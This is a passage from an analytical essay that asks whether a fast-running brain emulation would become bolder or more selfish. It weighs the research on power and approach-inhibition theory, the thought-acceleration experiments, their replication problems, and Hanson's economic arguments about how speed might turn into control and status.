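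For inhibition, objective power had an effect of −0.089 through subjective power and a direct effect of +0.166. These add up to +0.077, the overall correlation that went into the model. The positive direct effect means that, among people who feel equally powerful, those with more objective power show more inhibition.

Wei and Jiao interpret the direct route as power that its holder hasn't noticed. A person who has control may still feel powerless and act accordingly. But comparing people who feel equally powerful does not identify those who are unaware of their position. A chief executive and a clerk might both rate themselves as moderately powerful, even though the executive knows who runs the firm.

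Wei and Jiao count helping, donating and self-sacrifice as forms of inhibition, because these involve attending to others. Another possible explanation for the positive route is therefore that people in senior posts help more, as Tost would predict. The evidence for the positive route is only five effects, from 2,708 people, which is too few to decide between these explanations.

### What the comparison can show

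Subjective power's advantage probably comes partly from how researchers measure it. If the same person fills in one questionnaire about feeling powerful and another about speaking up at work, anything that biases both sets of answers in the same direction will raise the correlation. For example, someone who likes to think of himself as forceful will score high on both. A company's records of who holds which post don't have this problem.

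Objective measures, by contrast, can be very crude. Some of the studies used the size of a company's board or the concentration of its shares to predict the firm's acquisitions or environmental spending. We can learn little from a weak correlation there about how holding power affects one person's conduct. Wei and Jiao also corrected for measurement error only in the subjectively measured variables. The correction raised the correlation between subjective power and approach from 0.193 to 0.233, but the one for objective power only from 0.089 to 0.093. Even before the correction, the subjective correlation was about twice as large as the objective one, so the correction explains only part of the gap.

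A more serious problem is that "subjective power" in this analysis includes much more than a feeling. Wei and Jiao put the power to reward, the power to coerce and expert power in this category, along with experiments that assign people to roles. The Lego managers would count as having subjective power, although they had been promised control over other people's money. So would people whose power researchers measured with Yukl and Falbe's questionnaire. *Overview and Characteristics of Scales Assessing Power, Status, Dominance, and Prestige* lists one item from that questionnaire, "He/she has the authority to give you tasks or assignments", which is about somebody's position.

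Coding expert power as subjective is especially unhelpful here, because expert power can involve other people's real dependence on the expert. Grouping it with a general feeling of being powerful means the combined result can't show whether capability has an effect, or whether any effect comes from making people feel powerful or from making others need them.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Tost points out that people may feel powerful because they act in ways they associate with power, so some of the correlation could come from bold people concluding that they must have influence. The feeling also does not always predict behaviour better than the position does. In *The Source of Power Matters*, men's positions predicted their perceptions of sexual interest better than their general sense of power did. However, that study measured the sense of power with a single statement, because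 answers to the four positively worded statements were not very consistent with each other.

### Superior ability and the sense of power

Even if the feeling is all that matters, superior ability may not produce it. If Ilse filled in the Sense of Power scale while sitting idle on the company's server, she would score close to the minimum despite her expertise. She can't get people to listen to her, because nobody is asking. She doesn't make the decisions, and her wishes carry no weight. Running her ten times faster would not change her answers.

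Kim and May (2025), in *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, criticise the scale for a different reason. People can listen to somebody's views and then do the opposite, so a person could score highly without controlling anyone. Their questionnaire measures influence with blunter statements, such as "People take orders from me", and measures independence separately, with statements such as "I can ignore others when I make my decisions". The two scores were unrelated in one sample of 275 students, although this varied between samples. Feeling independent made people more likely to seek advice, while feeling influential made them less likely to. Anyone who claims that "feeling powerful" changes people therefore has to specify which feeling they mean. Ilse, whom the company can switch off, has little reason to feel either.

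Ability could still give Ilse a sense of power indirectly, by leading her to believe that she could influence people if she tried. If a manager takes ten minutes to answer a message, Ilse has almost a week to plan her reply. She might conclude that she could talk the manager into anything. That belief is what Anderson and colleagues meant by a sense of power, and on the modest version of the view it could change her even if the manager were impossible to persuade. Limiting what she controls would then protect her character only if she knew about the limits and believed in them.

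People who know they are far more able than others may become just as bold without thinking about influencing anyone, in which case the scale is too narrow. Neither the scale nor the recall method can support this claim, because the scale's questions are about influence over people and the recall method has participants remember having power over them. The 13 Lego managers provide the closest test in these experiments, because the experimenter praised them as well as promoting them.

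## The view that fast thinking itself produces a sense of power

Fast thinking might also make people feel powerful directly, whatever they believe about their influence or ability. The idea comes from mania, the abnormally elated state that occurs in bipolar disorder. People in a manic episode often have racing thoughts, and many become grandiose, greatly overestimating their importance or powers. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues suspected that the racing thoughts might help cause the elation, and they tested this by speeding up healthy people's thoughts.

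If this view is right, and emulations respond to fast thinking as students do, Ilse might feel powerful at 1,000 times human speed even though she knows that nobody consults her.

### Speeding up students' thoughts

Pronin and Wegner (2006), in *Manic thinking*, asked people to read elating or depressing statements at a controlled pace. People who read fast ended up in a better mood than people who read slowly, even when the statements were depressing. They also reported stronger feelings of power, creativity and energy, and higher self-esteem or grandiosity.

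*Psychological Effects of Thought Acceleration* (Pronin, Jacobs and Wegner, 2008) reports six more experiments. In Experiment 1, 79 undergraduates each had ten minutes to write down ways of earning a year's college tuition in one summer. The experimenter told one group to let their minds race and write down every idea, good or bad, and told the other group to evaluate each idea and write down only the good ones. Everyone then rated how fast their thoughts had felt, from 1 to 9, and how strongly they were feeling various emotions, from 1 to 5.

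The fast group wrote down more than twice as many ideas (15.6 on average, against 6.8). They also reported faster thinking (5.88 against 4.49) and stronger positive feelings (2.90 against 2.43). On the three items the researchers called feelings of power ("strong", "powerful" and "determined"), they averaged 2.85 against 2.39, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

The fast group felt better even though two research assistants rated their ideas as less creative than the slow group's (2.37 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The fast group also thought that only 44 per cent of their own ideas were good, compared with 57 per cent in the slow group. But the experimenter had also told the fast group to stop judging themselves and the slow group to keep doing it, and a break from self-criticism could itself make people feel stronger.

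The other five experiments used different methods. In the table, the faster group's score comes first in each pair.

| Task | Students | Felt thought speed | Positive feelings | Feelings of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out 63 ideas, or 7 ideas in the same time | 77 | 6.24 / 5.11 | 3.06 / 2.60 | 2.98 / 2.73 (not significant) |
| Suggesting ideas after hearing a tape, with or without freedom to repeat what was on it | 66 | 4.87 / 3.89 | 2.90 / 2.58 | 3.10 / 2.73 |
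| Solving easy or harder word problems | 26 | 5.46 / 3.31 | 3.15 / 2.51 | 2.84 / 2.25 (marginal) |
| Narrating a silent comedy at eight times normal speed, or at normal speed | 73, including a third group with a slowed clip | 5.58 / 4.12 | 2.43 / 1.88 | Not reported |
| Reading aloud at about twice or half normal speed | 33 | 6.59 / 3.89 | 4.89 / 3.39 (adjusted for starting mood) | Not reported |

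The faster group had more positive feelings in every experiment. The results for feelings of power were less consistent, with a clear difference in two of the four experiments that reported them. But all four differences were in the same direction, and their average, weighted by the number of students, was just under half a standard deviation. An effect of that size would be worth taking seriously if it is real and applies to emulations.

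### Felt speed and actual speed

The experiment with the tape is the most useful one for thinking about Ilse, because the students who felt faster may not have been thinking faster. All the students heard a group brainstorming about the tuition problem, then recorded suggestions of their own. Half expected a new audience and could reuse anything they had heard. The other half expected the people on the tape to hear their recording, so they had to come up with new ideas. Pronin and colleagues point out that this may well have made them think faster. But the students who could reuse ideas felt that their thoughts were moving faster, and they felt stronger.

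This suggests that felt thought speed matters more than speed by the clock. In all six experiments, the researchers tested for mediation by checking whether the effect on mood shrank after they accounted for felt speed. It shrank each time, though in three experiments the result fell just short of statistical significance. They describe the mediation as fairly weak and conclude that felt speed may be only part of the explanation. They also tested positive feelings as a whole, so the results don't show that felt speed explains feelings of power in particular.

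The order of the questions weakens the evidence further. In all six experiments, students rated their thought speed before they gave their final mood ratings. In an unpublished study that the researchers describe, people expected a student with fast thoughts to be in a better mood than one who thought at an ordinary speed. A participant who had just reported fast thoughts might therefore have inferred that she was in a good mood.

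### A feeling of strength

A runner who has just finished a fast mile might call herself "strong", "powerful" and "determined" without thinking anyone will do what she says. None of these words refers to another person, whereas the Sense of Power scale is about getting one's way with people. Pronin and colleagues also caution that their measures of positive feeling overlap heavily, so the students may have been in a good mood and agreed with anything flattering.

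The results on grandiosity come closer to measuring a belief about one's place among other people. Two of the experiments included a questionnaire with items such as "omnipotent" and "larger than life", and the faster group scored higher in both. In the two experiments with recorded speeches, judges who listened for boasting and for claims of unlikely power or status rated the faster group as more grandiose. The faster group was also more likely to keep talking after the experimenter told them that their time was up. In the experiment with the 63 ideas, 71 per cent did so, compared with 39 per cent of the slower group. In the experiment with the tape, the figures were 42 and 9 per cent.

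Talking over the person in charge resembles the disinhibition that approach-inhibition theory predicts in powerful people, but these students may have kept talking because they had more to say. They had just seen nine times as many ideas as the slower group, or had been allowed to repeat a whole tape of them. In the final experiment, which involved only reading aloud, the faster group reported lower self-esteem than the slower group (3.50 against 3.87).

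### Risk taking

Power supposedly makes people take more risks, and fast thinking may do the same. In *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking*, Chandler and Pronin (2012) had people read trivia aloud at a fast or slow pace and then play a game for real money. Each pump of a virtual balloon added five cents to the player's bank but made the balloon more likely to burst, which would lose the money (Association for Psychological Science, *Think Fast! Take Risks!*). The fast readers pumped more and burst more balloons. They also earned the least, according to the association's teaching note *Think Fast to Stay ‘Up’*, so their risk-taking was bad judgement, at least in this game.

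In a second experiment, people watched clips of waterfalls, iguanas and city scenes with fast, medium or slow cutting. The faster the cutting, the more willing people said they were to take risks in the next six months, such as having unprotected sex. In a doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Thought Speed and Variability on Psychological State*, Rosser (2014) notes that the fast groups expected fewer bad consequences from risks, but no more good ones. This only partly matches approach-inhibition theory, in which power draws attention to rewards. Similar behaviour can also have different causes. Alcohol makes people bolder, for example, but that doesn't show that drinkers have the psychology of powerful people.

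In *When the Mind Races* (2013), Pronin proposes that the experience of thinking fast is a signal to act, and that good mood, confidence and risk taking all help a person act quickly. Someone who meets a moose on a running trail, for example, needs all three. This explanation doesn't involve power or a feeling of superiority.

### Mania and dominance

Some evidence connects mania with a sense of power over people. *Mania Risk is Associated with Dominance Behavior in an Interpersonal Negotiation Task* (Fulford, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) studied 100 students who met in small groups to divide $25,000 in bonuses among fictional employees, with each student arguing for one employee. The students also filled in a questionnaire about lifelong tendencies that predict mania, and 89 of them completed the Sense of Power scale.

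Students at higher risk of mania had a somewhat stronger sense of power (a correlation of 0.24). Their peers were also somewhat more likely to describe them with words like "arrogant", "smug" and "dominant" (0.25). The higher-risk students did not speak for significantly longer, and their peers were no more likely to call them confident or successful.

These correlations are small, and the one with sense of power may arise partly because the questionnaires overlap. One of the statements about mania risk, "I am so good at controlling others that it sometimes scares me", would also fit the Sense of Power scale. Fulford and colleagues also found that the students' sense of power was unrelated to how dominantly they behaved in the meeting. More importantly, nobody measured how fast the students were thinking. People prone to mania differ from others in energy, ambition and mood, and any of these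 could make them domineering.

### An independent test

In 2014, Rosser observed that research on thought speed came largely from Pronin's group. Rosser and Wright (2016), in *The Impact of Thought Speed and Variability on Psychological State*, then ran a larger online test, with a final sample of 263 people from a full dataset of 603. Participants read neutral statements at Pronin's fast or slow pace. Some read 63 different statements, while others read the same three 21 times each. The researchers varied repetition because Pronin and Jacobs, in *Thought Speed, Mood, and the Experience of Mental Motion* (2008), had proposed that repetitive fast thinking prompts anxiety.

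The fast readers became more activated, which in this study meant that they agreed more with statements such as "Right now I feel impulsive". Their mood did not improve significantly. It was better than the slow readers' mood, at 61 against 57 on a scale of 0 to 100, mainly because the slow readers' mood had fallen. Fast, repetitive reading didn't make people anxious.

Boredom could explain why slow reading lowered people's mood. In the last experiment by Pronin and colleagues, the text described an ordinary student's day, including brushing her teeth. The timings they give imply that the fast version lasted about two and a half minutes and the slow version nearly fifteen, with a four-second pause after every line. Rosser and Wright acknowledge that their own tasks also differed in length and that they did not measure boredom. Boredom can't fully explain the results, because the fast readers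 in the earlier experiment ended up happier than they started. Rosser and Wright suggest that the effect may depend on a person's starting mood. *Thought Acceleration Boosts Positive Mood* (Yang, Friedman-Wheeler and Pronin, 2014) did find that fast reading lifted the mood of people with mild to moderate symptoms of depression.

Rosser and Wright did not ask about feelings of power, and nobody else appears to have published a direct replication of that result. Two other psychologists had reported a related finding, that mood improves when thoughts move from topic to topic instead of returning to the same one. FORRT's *The effect of mental progression on mood* records a failed 2019 replication, with an effect very close to zero. Because that finding concerns the variety of thoughts and not their speed, the failure is only a mild reason to doubt Pronin's results.

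There is fair evidence that making people think faster than usual energises them, weaker evidence that it makes them feel strong, and almost no evidence that it makes them feel able to control other people.

### Why Ilse would not feel fast

Even if all of these results were solid, they would not apply to an emulation merely because it runs fast. Suppose that Ilse works in a virtual office that runs at the same speed as she does. The computer stores a complete description of the state of her brain. At each step, it calculates the next state from the current one and from whatever her senses are receiving:

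*next state* = *F*(*current state*, *current input*)

This rule does not include outside time. If the company speeds up the computer so that each step takes a thousandth as long, and the office supplies the same input at each step, her brain goes through exactly the same states in the same order. Her memories and moods are part of those states, and her words follow from them. So if she would rate her thought speed at 5 out of 9 when running at human speed, she will also rate it at 5 when running 1,000 times faster.

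An emulated person can't detect that her thinking has sped up by comparing it with her body, because her emulated heartbeat, breathing and hormones have sped up by the same factor. Even if her experience felt faster in some way that left no trace in her brain, that feeling couldn't affect what she does, so it couldn't make her bolder or more selfish.

Unlike Ilse, the students had a norm to compare with, so they could notice that something was unusual. Text or ideas came to them faster than they were used to, while the rest of their minds and bodies ran at the normal rate. Ilse would be thinking 1,000 times faster without feeling it, whereas the students in the tape experiment felt faster without any sign that they were thinking faster.

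Pronin and colleagues suggest that fast thinking may also affect mood in ways that people don't notice. For example, a rapid series of new thoughts might activate the brain's dopamine system, which is involved in reward. This would not affect Ilse either. Her dopamine system responds to how many new thoughts she has per subjective second, and uniform acceleration leaves that number unchanged.

The argument depends on the acceleration being uniform. If engineers sped up only parts of Ilse's brain, or sped up her brain but not her emulated body, she might well notice and might experience something like racing thoughts. The company could also produce racing thoughts without changing the hardware, by sending her documents at twice the rate at which she comfortably reads. She would then be in the same position as the students, but so would an emulation running at ordinary human speed if it were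 sent documents too quickly. A manager who worries about these effects should therefore look at how Ilse's work is paced, which can't be inferred from the speed ratio.

### What would restore the analogy

Ilse can discover her speed by comparing herself with the outside world. Suppose she is watching the company's lift through a camera when her speed ratio goes from 1 to 1,000. Doors that used to close in four seconds would now seem to her to take more than an hour. She would realise that something had changed, though her thoughts would seem no quicker than before. If she could not see outside, she would not notice the change.

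Any thrill from thinking faster might not last. The fast readers in Rosser and Wright's experiment rated their thought speed four times, and by the fourth rating it had returned to its starting level. They had stopped reading by then, so this doesn't show how people adapt to a contrast that continues. But an emulation that has spent subjective years at one speed has had plenty of time to get used to it, while one that changes speed several times a day would experience the contrast each time.

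Contact with slow people would also remind Ilse of her speed, but students in the fast groups received more material per second than usual, while an emulation watching the outside world receives far less per subjective second. If a human colleague types five letters a second, Ilse sees one letter every 200 subjective seconds. Pronin's slow readers got a letter every 0.17 seconds, and their mood fell. If these experiments apply to waiting for human beings at all, they suggest that Ilse would find it tedious. She might still come to look down on slow people, but that would be a judgement about them rather than an effect of how fast she thinks.

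She could also be told her speed ratio. If she shares the common belief that fast thinkers feel good, she might talk herself into feeling good. She might also conclude that she outranks everyone outside. In that case, her belief about her rank would have caused the change in her.

Pronin's experiments can't test whether believing that you think faster than other people makes you feel powerful, because nobody told the students that they did. A better experiment would not change how fast the students worked, but would falsely tell some of them that a test had shown their brains to be exceptionally fast. Researchers could then ask those students whether they felt strong and, separately, whether they expected to get their way with other people.

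## The view that speed turns into control

If fast minds soon gained control over others, it would matter less whether speed itself changes people. On this view, running at 1,000 times human speed might not change Ilse directly, but it would win her money, shares or a senior post. She would then have structural power, which would affect her in whatever way it affects other people.

This is mainly a claim about economics, and Hanson has developed it furthest. He wanted to know how fast emulations would run in a competitive economy and who would pay for the speed, rather than to explain corruption. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), he predicted that faster emulations would tend to be richer, to be bosses and to win arguments.

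### How a fast mind could gain control

When two emulations bargain, the faster one has more time to think between remarks. If it runs 21 times faster, a ten-second pause gives it three and a half minutes. Hanson expects the private gain from out-thinking the other side to grow with the stakes, so people would pay for speed in important negotiations. But only relative speed helps, so if both sides speed up equally, both have spent money for no advantage. Hanson lists overly fast emulations and excess negotiation costs among the likely market failures of such an economy. Winning also brings power only to whoever gets the proceeds, which would be the company if Ilse talked the tax authority into a huge refund.

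Speed also lets one person do work that would otherwise need several. Suppose two halves of a program have to fit together. A company can give them to two workers, who must then keep talking to each other, or give both to one worker running twice as fast. The single worker needs no meetings, but she has to switch between tasks and may be less suited to one of them. Hanson thinks the single fast worker is often the better choice in design and management, where coordination matters most. He imagines very fast programmers spending their subjective lifetimes on a single software system.

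The programmer of such a system would be hard to replace, which would give her power over its owner. However, Hanson also expects that emulations could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An owner with access to the archive could respond to a dispute by restarting the programmer from last week's copy, with nearly all her knowledge intact, though the copy might start the same dispute again.

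Fast emulations also do more paid work per outside hour, though they cost more to run. If an emulation earns *w* for each subjective hour of work, its hardware costs *c* for each subjective hour, and its speed ratio is *s*, then while it is working:

*surplus per outside hour* = *s* × (*w* − *c*)

If an emulation earns 1.1 and costs 1 per subjective hour, it saves 0.1 per outside hour at human speed and 100 at 1,000 times human speed. Speed multiplies the margin between wage and cost, but that margin may be small. Hanson expects competition among copies to push almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and support. If wages fall to that cost, emulations save nothing at any speed.

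Investment income, by contrast, accrues at the same calendar rate however fast its owner thinks. Hanson works from the assumption that an emulation economy would double every month. Savings that grew with the economy would take 83 subjective years to double for an emulation at 1,000 times human speed, but only about 44 subjective minutes for a retired one at a thousandth of human speed. So speed helps wage earners much more than people who live on capital.

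A very fast manager who does the work of several people might also earn their combined pay. Hanson suggests that such a manager could afford to own more of the firm, which would reduce conflicts between owners and managers. This mechanism leads more directly to structural power than his others, because a large shareholder is hard to dismiss and can help dismiss other people.

Finally, Hanson expects fast minds to be harder to read. When emulations of different speeds talk, the faster one has time to study a flicker of annoyance on the other's face and choose its own expression. He also thinks that bosses might demand to read their subordinates' emotional expressions directly from the hardware while hiding their own feelings. Bosses would need authority to do this, not just speed. If the company can inspect Ilse's emulated brain, she may be easy to read however fast she thinks. A boss whom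 nobody can read is also hard to hold accountable, so hiding feelings could help someone gain power and also remove a restraint on it.

Speed may also lead to control through delegation. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, describes how an empire may have to let local governors act on their own if a province can rebel and dig in before the army arrives from the capital. A slow board of directors facing fast competitors would have the same reason to let a fast manager decide alone. The manager would then have the discretion that Sturm and Antonakis consider essential to power, even if the board only wanted quicker decisions.

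### One manager in place of twenty-one

Hanson illustrates the advantage of fast managers with a firm of 341 people. Its 256 workers are in teams of four, so they need 64 line bosses. If every four bosses also need a boss, there are 16 managers above the line bosses, 4 above those, and 1 at the top. These 21 upper managers spend most of their time in meetings.

Hanson replaces all 21 managers with one emulation running 21 times faster than the workers. If the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, this manager costs about as much to run as the 21 did. It also removes the need for meetings among them. Line bosses temporarily run at the manager's speed when they meet with him.

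The manager lives through 21 subjective days in each outside day. If each of the 64 line bosses needs an hour with him every outside day, he has about three hours of meetings per subjective day. A human manager could not fit 64 hours of meetings into a day, and many struggle with far fewer direct reports. In a Gartner survey described in Fortune (2026), 75 per cent of human resources leaders believed managers were already overwhelmed by their expanding responsibilities.

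Each line boss would meet the manager every day, which the manager would experience as once every three subjective weeks. This matters for Tost's prediction that requests from real subordinates make powerful people feel responsible. The manager would still hear requests every day, but he might know the people making them less well than a human boss would.

In the example, the firm needs a manager and pays for speed because speed is useful in that job. This doesn't show that speed gets anyone promoted. If firms generally paid to speed up their managers, most fast emulations might be powerful because powerful posts come with fast hardware. Ilse, whom the company has sped up to do tax work, would be no closer to running it.

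One objection is that the firm could speed up everybody. Sixteen workers at 16 times human speed do as much work as 256 at human speed, and they need only four line bosses and one chief executive. The firm would then have only 21 people to coordinate and would need far less memory to store their minds.

| | Everyone at human speed | One fast manager | Everyone at 16 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
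| Workers | 256 | 256 | 16 |
| Line bosses | 64 | 64 | 4 |
| Higher managers | 21 | 1, at 21 times human speed | 1 |
| People below the top manager | 340 | 320 | 20 |

Hanson replies that faster emulations must be closer together to talk without noticeable delays, and central locations are expensive. He concludes that they should run only as fast as the tasks they coordinate with require. The argument is weak at 16 times human speed, because Hanson estimates that emulations at that speed could meet comfortably across about 1,000 kilometres. It would matter more at much higher speeds.

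He makes a better argument about the timing of work. Most tasks need to be done by a particular time, and finishing much earlier brings little reward. Some firms also need many different skills. A firm translating a book into 256 languages can't manage with 16 translators, however fast, unless each knows 16 of the languages.

The chief executive of the all-fast firm would think much faster than any human customer but no faster than the people he manages, and he would have authority over 20 people instead of 320. An economy could therefore contain many fast minds with little control over anyone.

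A firm might also need less management. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* proposes that a technology's effect on hierarchy depends on how it changes managers' capacity to supervise and subordinates' need for supervision. It predicts that collaboration software will reduce the role of managers. Running a manager faster increases the capacity to supervise, but that capacity is less useful when a team coordinates itself well.

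### Speed as a mark of status

Hanson says that among emulations, "Fast is basically high class, high status." He expects fast emulations to have many features people already associate with high status. They would tend to be bosses, hold more wealth, host meetings, occupy the best locations, and hear news and adopt fashions first. Slow emulations would include retirees and those too poor to afford speed. They might also seem close to death, because the civilisation might collapse before a very slow emulation finishes a conversation. An emulation running at a millionth of human speed experiences only about a minute in two years.

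Hanson also expects speeds to cluster, because people who work or socialise together want to run at similar speeds. He estimates that neighbouring clusters would differ in speed by about a factor of eight, which would make class differences easy to see.

Hanson's earlier post *What Status Ems?* lists 21 possible sources of status among emulations, including wealth, skill in conversation and the number of active copies. Speed is not on the list, and commanding or controlling other high-status emulations is only one item. Hanson also acknowledges there that the origins of status are poorly understood, so his later prediction is best taken as an informed guess.

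Even if the guess is right, expensive hardware in the city centre could make Ilse upper class without giving her any say over her own work. Speed at a given moment may be a poor guide even to status. Hanson expects emulations to take their leisure at high speed, so a worker could have a whole day off and return after two minutes of outside time. This requires running 720 times faster than the outside world, so during those two minutes a plumber might be far faster than the head of the firm. Hanson suggests that status might follow typical speed instead.

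Hanson expects emulations to feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Yet in his scenario humans start out owning everything, and many live well on their investments. In a review for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects to calling such people marginal, since they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". An emulation that judged rank by speed could easily feel superior to the humans who owned its hardware. If Caplan is right, the slowest people in this society could have a great deal of power despite their low status.

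### What has to happen before speed becomes power

A fast mind needs some way to affect the world outside. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* describes a room where a year passes during each outside day, and nobody inside can send or receive anything until the door opens. A researcher there may have to wait a year for the answer to one email. The essay suggests that a hedge fund might still profit by sending in its analysts for a year of research, because it could then act before its competitors. A mind on a sealed server could never send its results out.

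A connection doesn't guarantee much influence either. Sandberg notes that good decisions still have to wait for information. But even one sentence a day could have a lot of influence if a minister acts on it.

The fast mind must also be able to keep some of what it earns. High-speed share trading shows why. Sandberg reports that trading delays fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010, and cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage could be worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The profits went to the firms that used the trading algorithms. An emulation without property rights might resent this arrangement, as the algorithms could not, but its earnings would also go to whoever used it.

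Political rules could also turn speed into power. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Under a simple version of that rule, a citizen running 21 times faster than another would have 21 times as many votes.

Finally, somebody must come to depend, in Emerson's sense, on what the fast mind produces. Hanson himself describes a kind of cheap labour that could prevent this dependence. Some emulations might let anyone copy them and put them to work for little more than the cost of the hardware. Employers would then pay other workers more only if they were better than these emulations.

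A mind can also gain power without ownership if others depend on it. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested that humans would control emulations from the beginning, Hanson replied that control isn't always easy, and gave shareholders' "control" over public companies as an example. If owners can't understand or replace a fast manager, that manager may have power over them.

### When the change would come

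On this view, Ilse's character should change when she gains control, not when she speeds up. A slow emulation given the same shares and authority should change in the same way, at least per subjective year. If Ilse expects a promotion, the change might begin slightly before she gets it, as seems to have happened with the Lego managers.

A domineering fast manager would not by itself confirm the view, because firms might have selected a domineering person. Hanson expects emulations to behave like people who gain and keep power today, selling themselves harder, asking more directly for what they want, and flattering their bosses more. But he also expects most of them to be subjectively old, and therefore more agreeable and less inclined to lie or commit crimes. These traits could make a fast manager seem more or less corrupt than a human one before power had any effect.

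Ilse could also experience a very long wait for control. If the company takes an outside year to decide on her promotion, she lives through 1,000 subjective years in that time. Hanson thinks emulations would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. At Ilse's speed, 300 subjective years pass in under four months, so she would probably have retired before the company decided.

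## How well the human findings on power hold up

All four views assume that power, or something like it, changes people, and they differ only on the cause. If the changes are small or unreliable in ordinary people, even a real promotion might do little to Ilse's character, and there would be less reason to fear that speed could change it.

### The largest review

*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of the full set of predictions that Keltner and colleagues made in 2003. It combines 1,712 effects into averages, drawing on 813 separate samples with a total of 269,534 participants.

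Sabey and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports the theory well. Power was more strongly linked to approach, such as good mood and uninhibited behaviour, than to inhibition. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder*, power increases attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats. A powerful person may therefore be eager for rewards and still fairly alert to danger, so penalties may help restrain a powerful emulation.

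The review also found that power affects behaviour mostly through emotion and less through thought. People with more power reported more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people with less reported more fear, nervousness and distress. If good mood makes powerful people bold, good mood from other sources might have a similar effect. The students in Pronin's fast groups were happier than those in the slow groups, so they could have resembled powerful people without feeling powerful. But it is hard to tell from correlations whether good mood comes before boldness, since people who act boldly and succeed may feel good as a result.

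The business school also describes powerful people as thinking "more quickly". This probably refers to the automatic thinking that Keltner and colleagues predicted. Either way, it would be an effect of power on thought, so it isn't evidence that quick thinking produces power.

These links were weak in Wei and Jiao's smaller meta-analysis. If subjective power and approach both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with an above-average sense of power are also above average in approach. The figure for objective power is 53, and it would be 50 if power and approach were unrelated.

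### Publication bias

Having 269,534 participants makes chance errors small, but it doesn't remove errors that many of the studies share. One such error is publication bias. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, so the average effect in published studies can be too high.

Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group (the standard deviation). Suppose recalling power has a tiny true effect, *d* = 0.1, and many laboratories test it with 30 people in each group. With groups this small, *d* must reach about 0.52 to count as statistically significant. If journals accepted only significant results in the expected direction, every published study would report an effect at least five times the true one, and a meta-analysis of those studies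 would too. Real publication bias is less extreme, but it inflates effects in the same way.

Burgmer and Englich (2012) reported that people who recalled having power became much better at golf putting (*d* = 0.71) and darts (*d* = 0.73). In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) point out that these estimates were very uncertain. The golf result was compatible with any true effect between 0.03 and 1.38.

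Cusack and colleagues first had 73 students write about a time they had power over someone, or about an ordinary interaction the day before. Each student then took eight putts from 150 centimetres and was promised a piece of candy for every one holed. Those who had recalled power holed 4.25 on average, against 4.05 for the others. The students were holing more putts than the original participants had, so the researchers doubled the distance for another 70 people, and the averages were 2.31 and 1.71. Neither difference was significant. They also ran three online experiments, two with a drawing task and one with a word search.

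Across the 603 people who did the motor tasks, the effect was 0.09 and could easily have been zero. Adding the original data raised it to 0.19. The essays in the first experiment suggest a reason to distrust the method. Independent raters scored the power essays an average of 5.43 out of 8 for how much power they described, compared with 1.25 for the others, but the people who wrote the power essays recalled feeling only slightly more in charge than the other writers did (3.53 against 3.27 out of 5).

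Because the task was golf putting, this failure is weak evidence on whether managers become selfish. It matters more as a test of the recall method, a form of social priming, in which researchers remind people of an idea and see whether it affects what they do next. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of such experiments. Of the 18 whose teams included an original author, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect size across the 18 was 0.40. None of the 52 by independent teams found such an effect, and their average was 0.002.

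The original researchers might be better at running their own experiments than other teams are, or they might make choices, perhaps without noticing, that favour the result they expect. Either way, an effect that no independent team can reproduce is a poor basis for predicting how emulations would behave.

A more favourable meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), found a moderate effect of priming on behaviour. However, a meta-analysis that includes original experiments can be skewed by their publication bias, so the independent replications deserve more weight. Both reviews cover priming in general, so neither settles whether recalling power in particular has an effect.

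### When participants guess the hypothesis

Experiments on power have another weakness, which would remain even if journals published every result. Participants who write an essay about having power, and then answer questions about taking risks, may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The experiment would then measure what people believe about the powerful, and many people believe that the powerful are bold and selfish.

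Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, note that 54 per cent of the manipulations in a review of 399 power experiments used priming. They tested how much this matters in an online study with 1,632 participants. Some participants recalled having power over somebody, or somebody having power over them. Others received real control without any mention of power. Each of these allocators divided five lottery tickets among five receivers while an observer watched. Allocators could not keep any tickets. The researchers compared the allocators with the observers, who received the same pay and controlled nothing.

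Half of the participants in each condition then rated how powerful they felt, a common check that the manipulation has worked. At the end of the study, all participants tried to pick its hypothesis from a list of 18 relationships, with a ten-cent bonus for choosing the right one, and then stated the direction of the relationship. The table shows how many correctly identified the hypothesis that power increases risk taking.

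| | Did not rate how powerful they felt | Rated how powerful they felt |
|---|---|---|
| Real control over tickets | 7% | 32% |
| Recalled power | 33% | 46% |

Overall, 39 per cent guessed the hypothesis correctly in the recall conditions and 20 per cent in the ticket conditions. These figures are probably too high, because some people may have worked it out only when they saw it on the list. When Khademi and colleagues asked what the study was about, far fewer mentioned power or risk (11 and 3 per cent). Still, merely asking people how powerful they feel seems to reveal a good deal about the hypothesis.

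Participants also rated their willingness to take risks and completed two risk-taking tasks for real money. One was a version of the balloon game that Chandler and Pronin used to study fast thinking. In the other, participants chose repeatedly between a 50 per cent chance of $7 and a guaranteed sum that rose by 25 cents with each choice.

With the recall and ticket conditions combined, people with power rated their willingness to take risks 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale. But they took no more risks for money in either task. The balloon result is precise enough to make an effect larger than about an eighth of a standard deviation unlikely.

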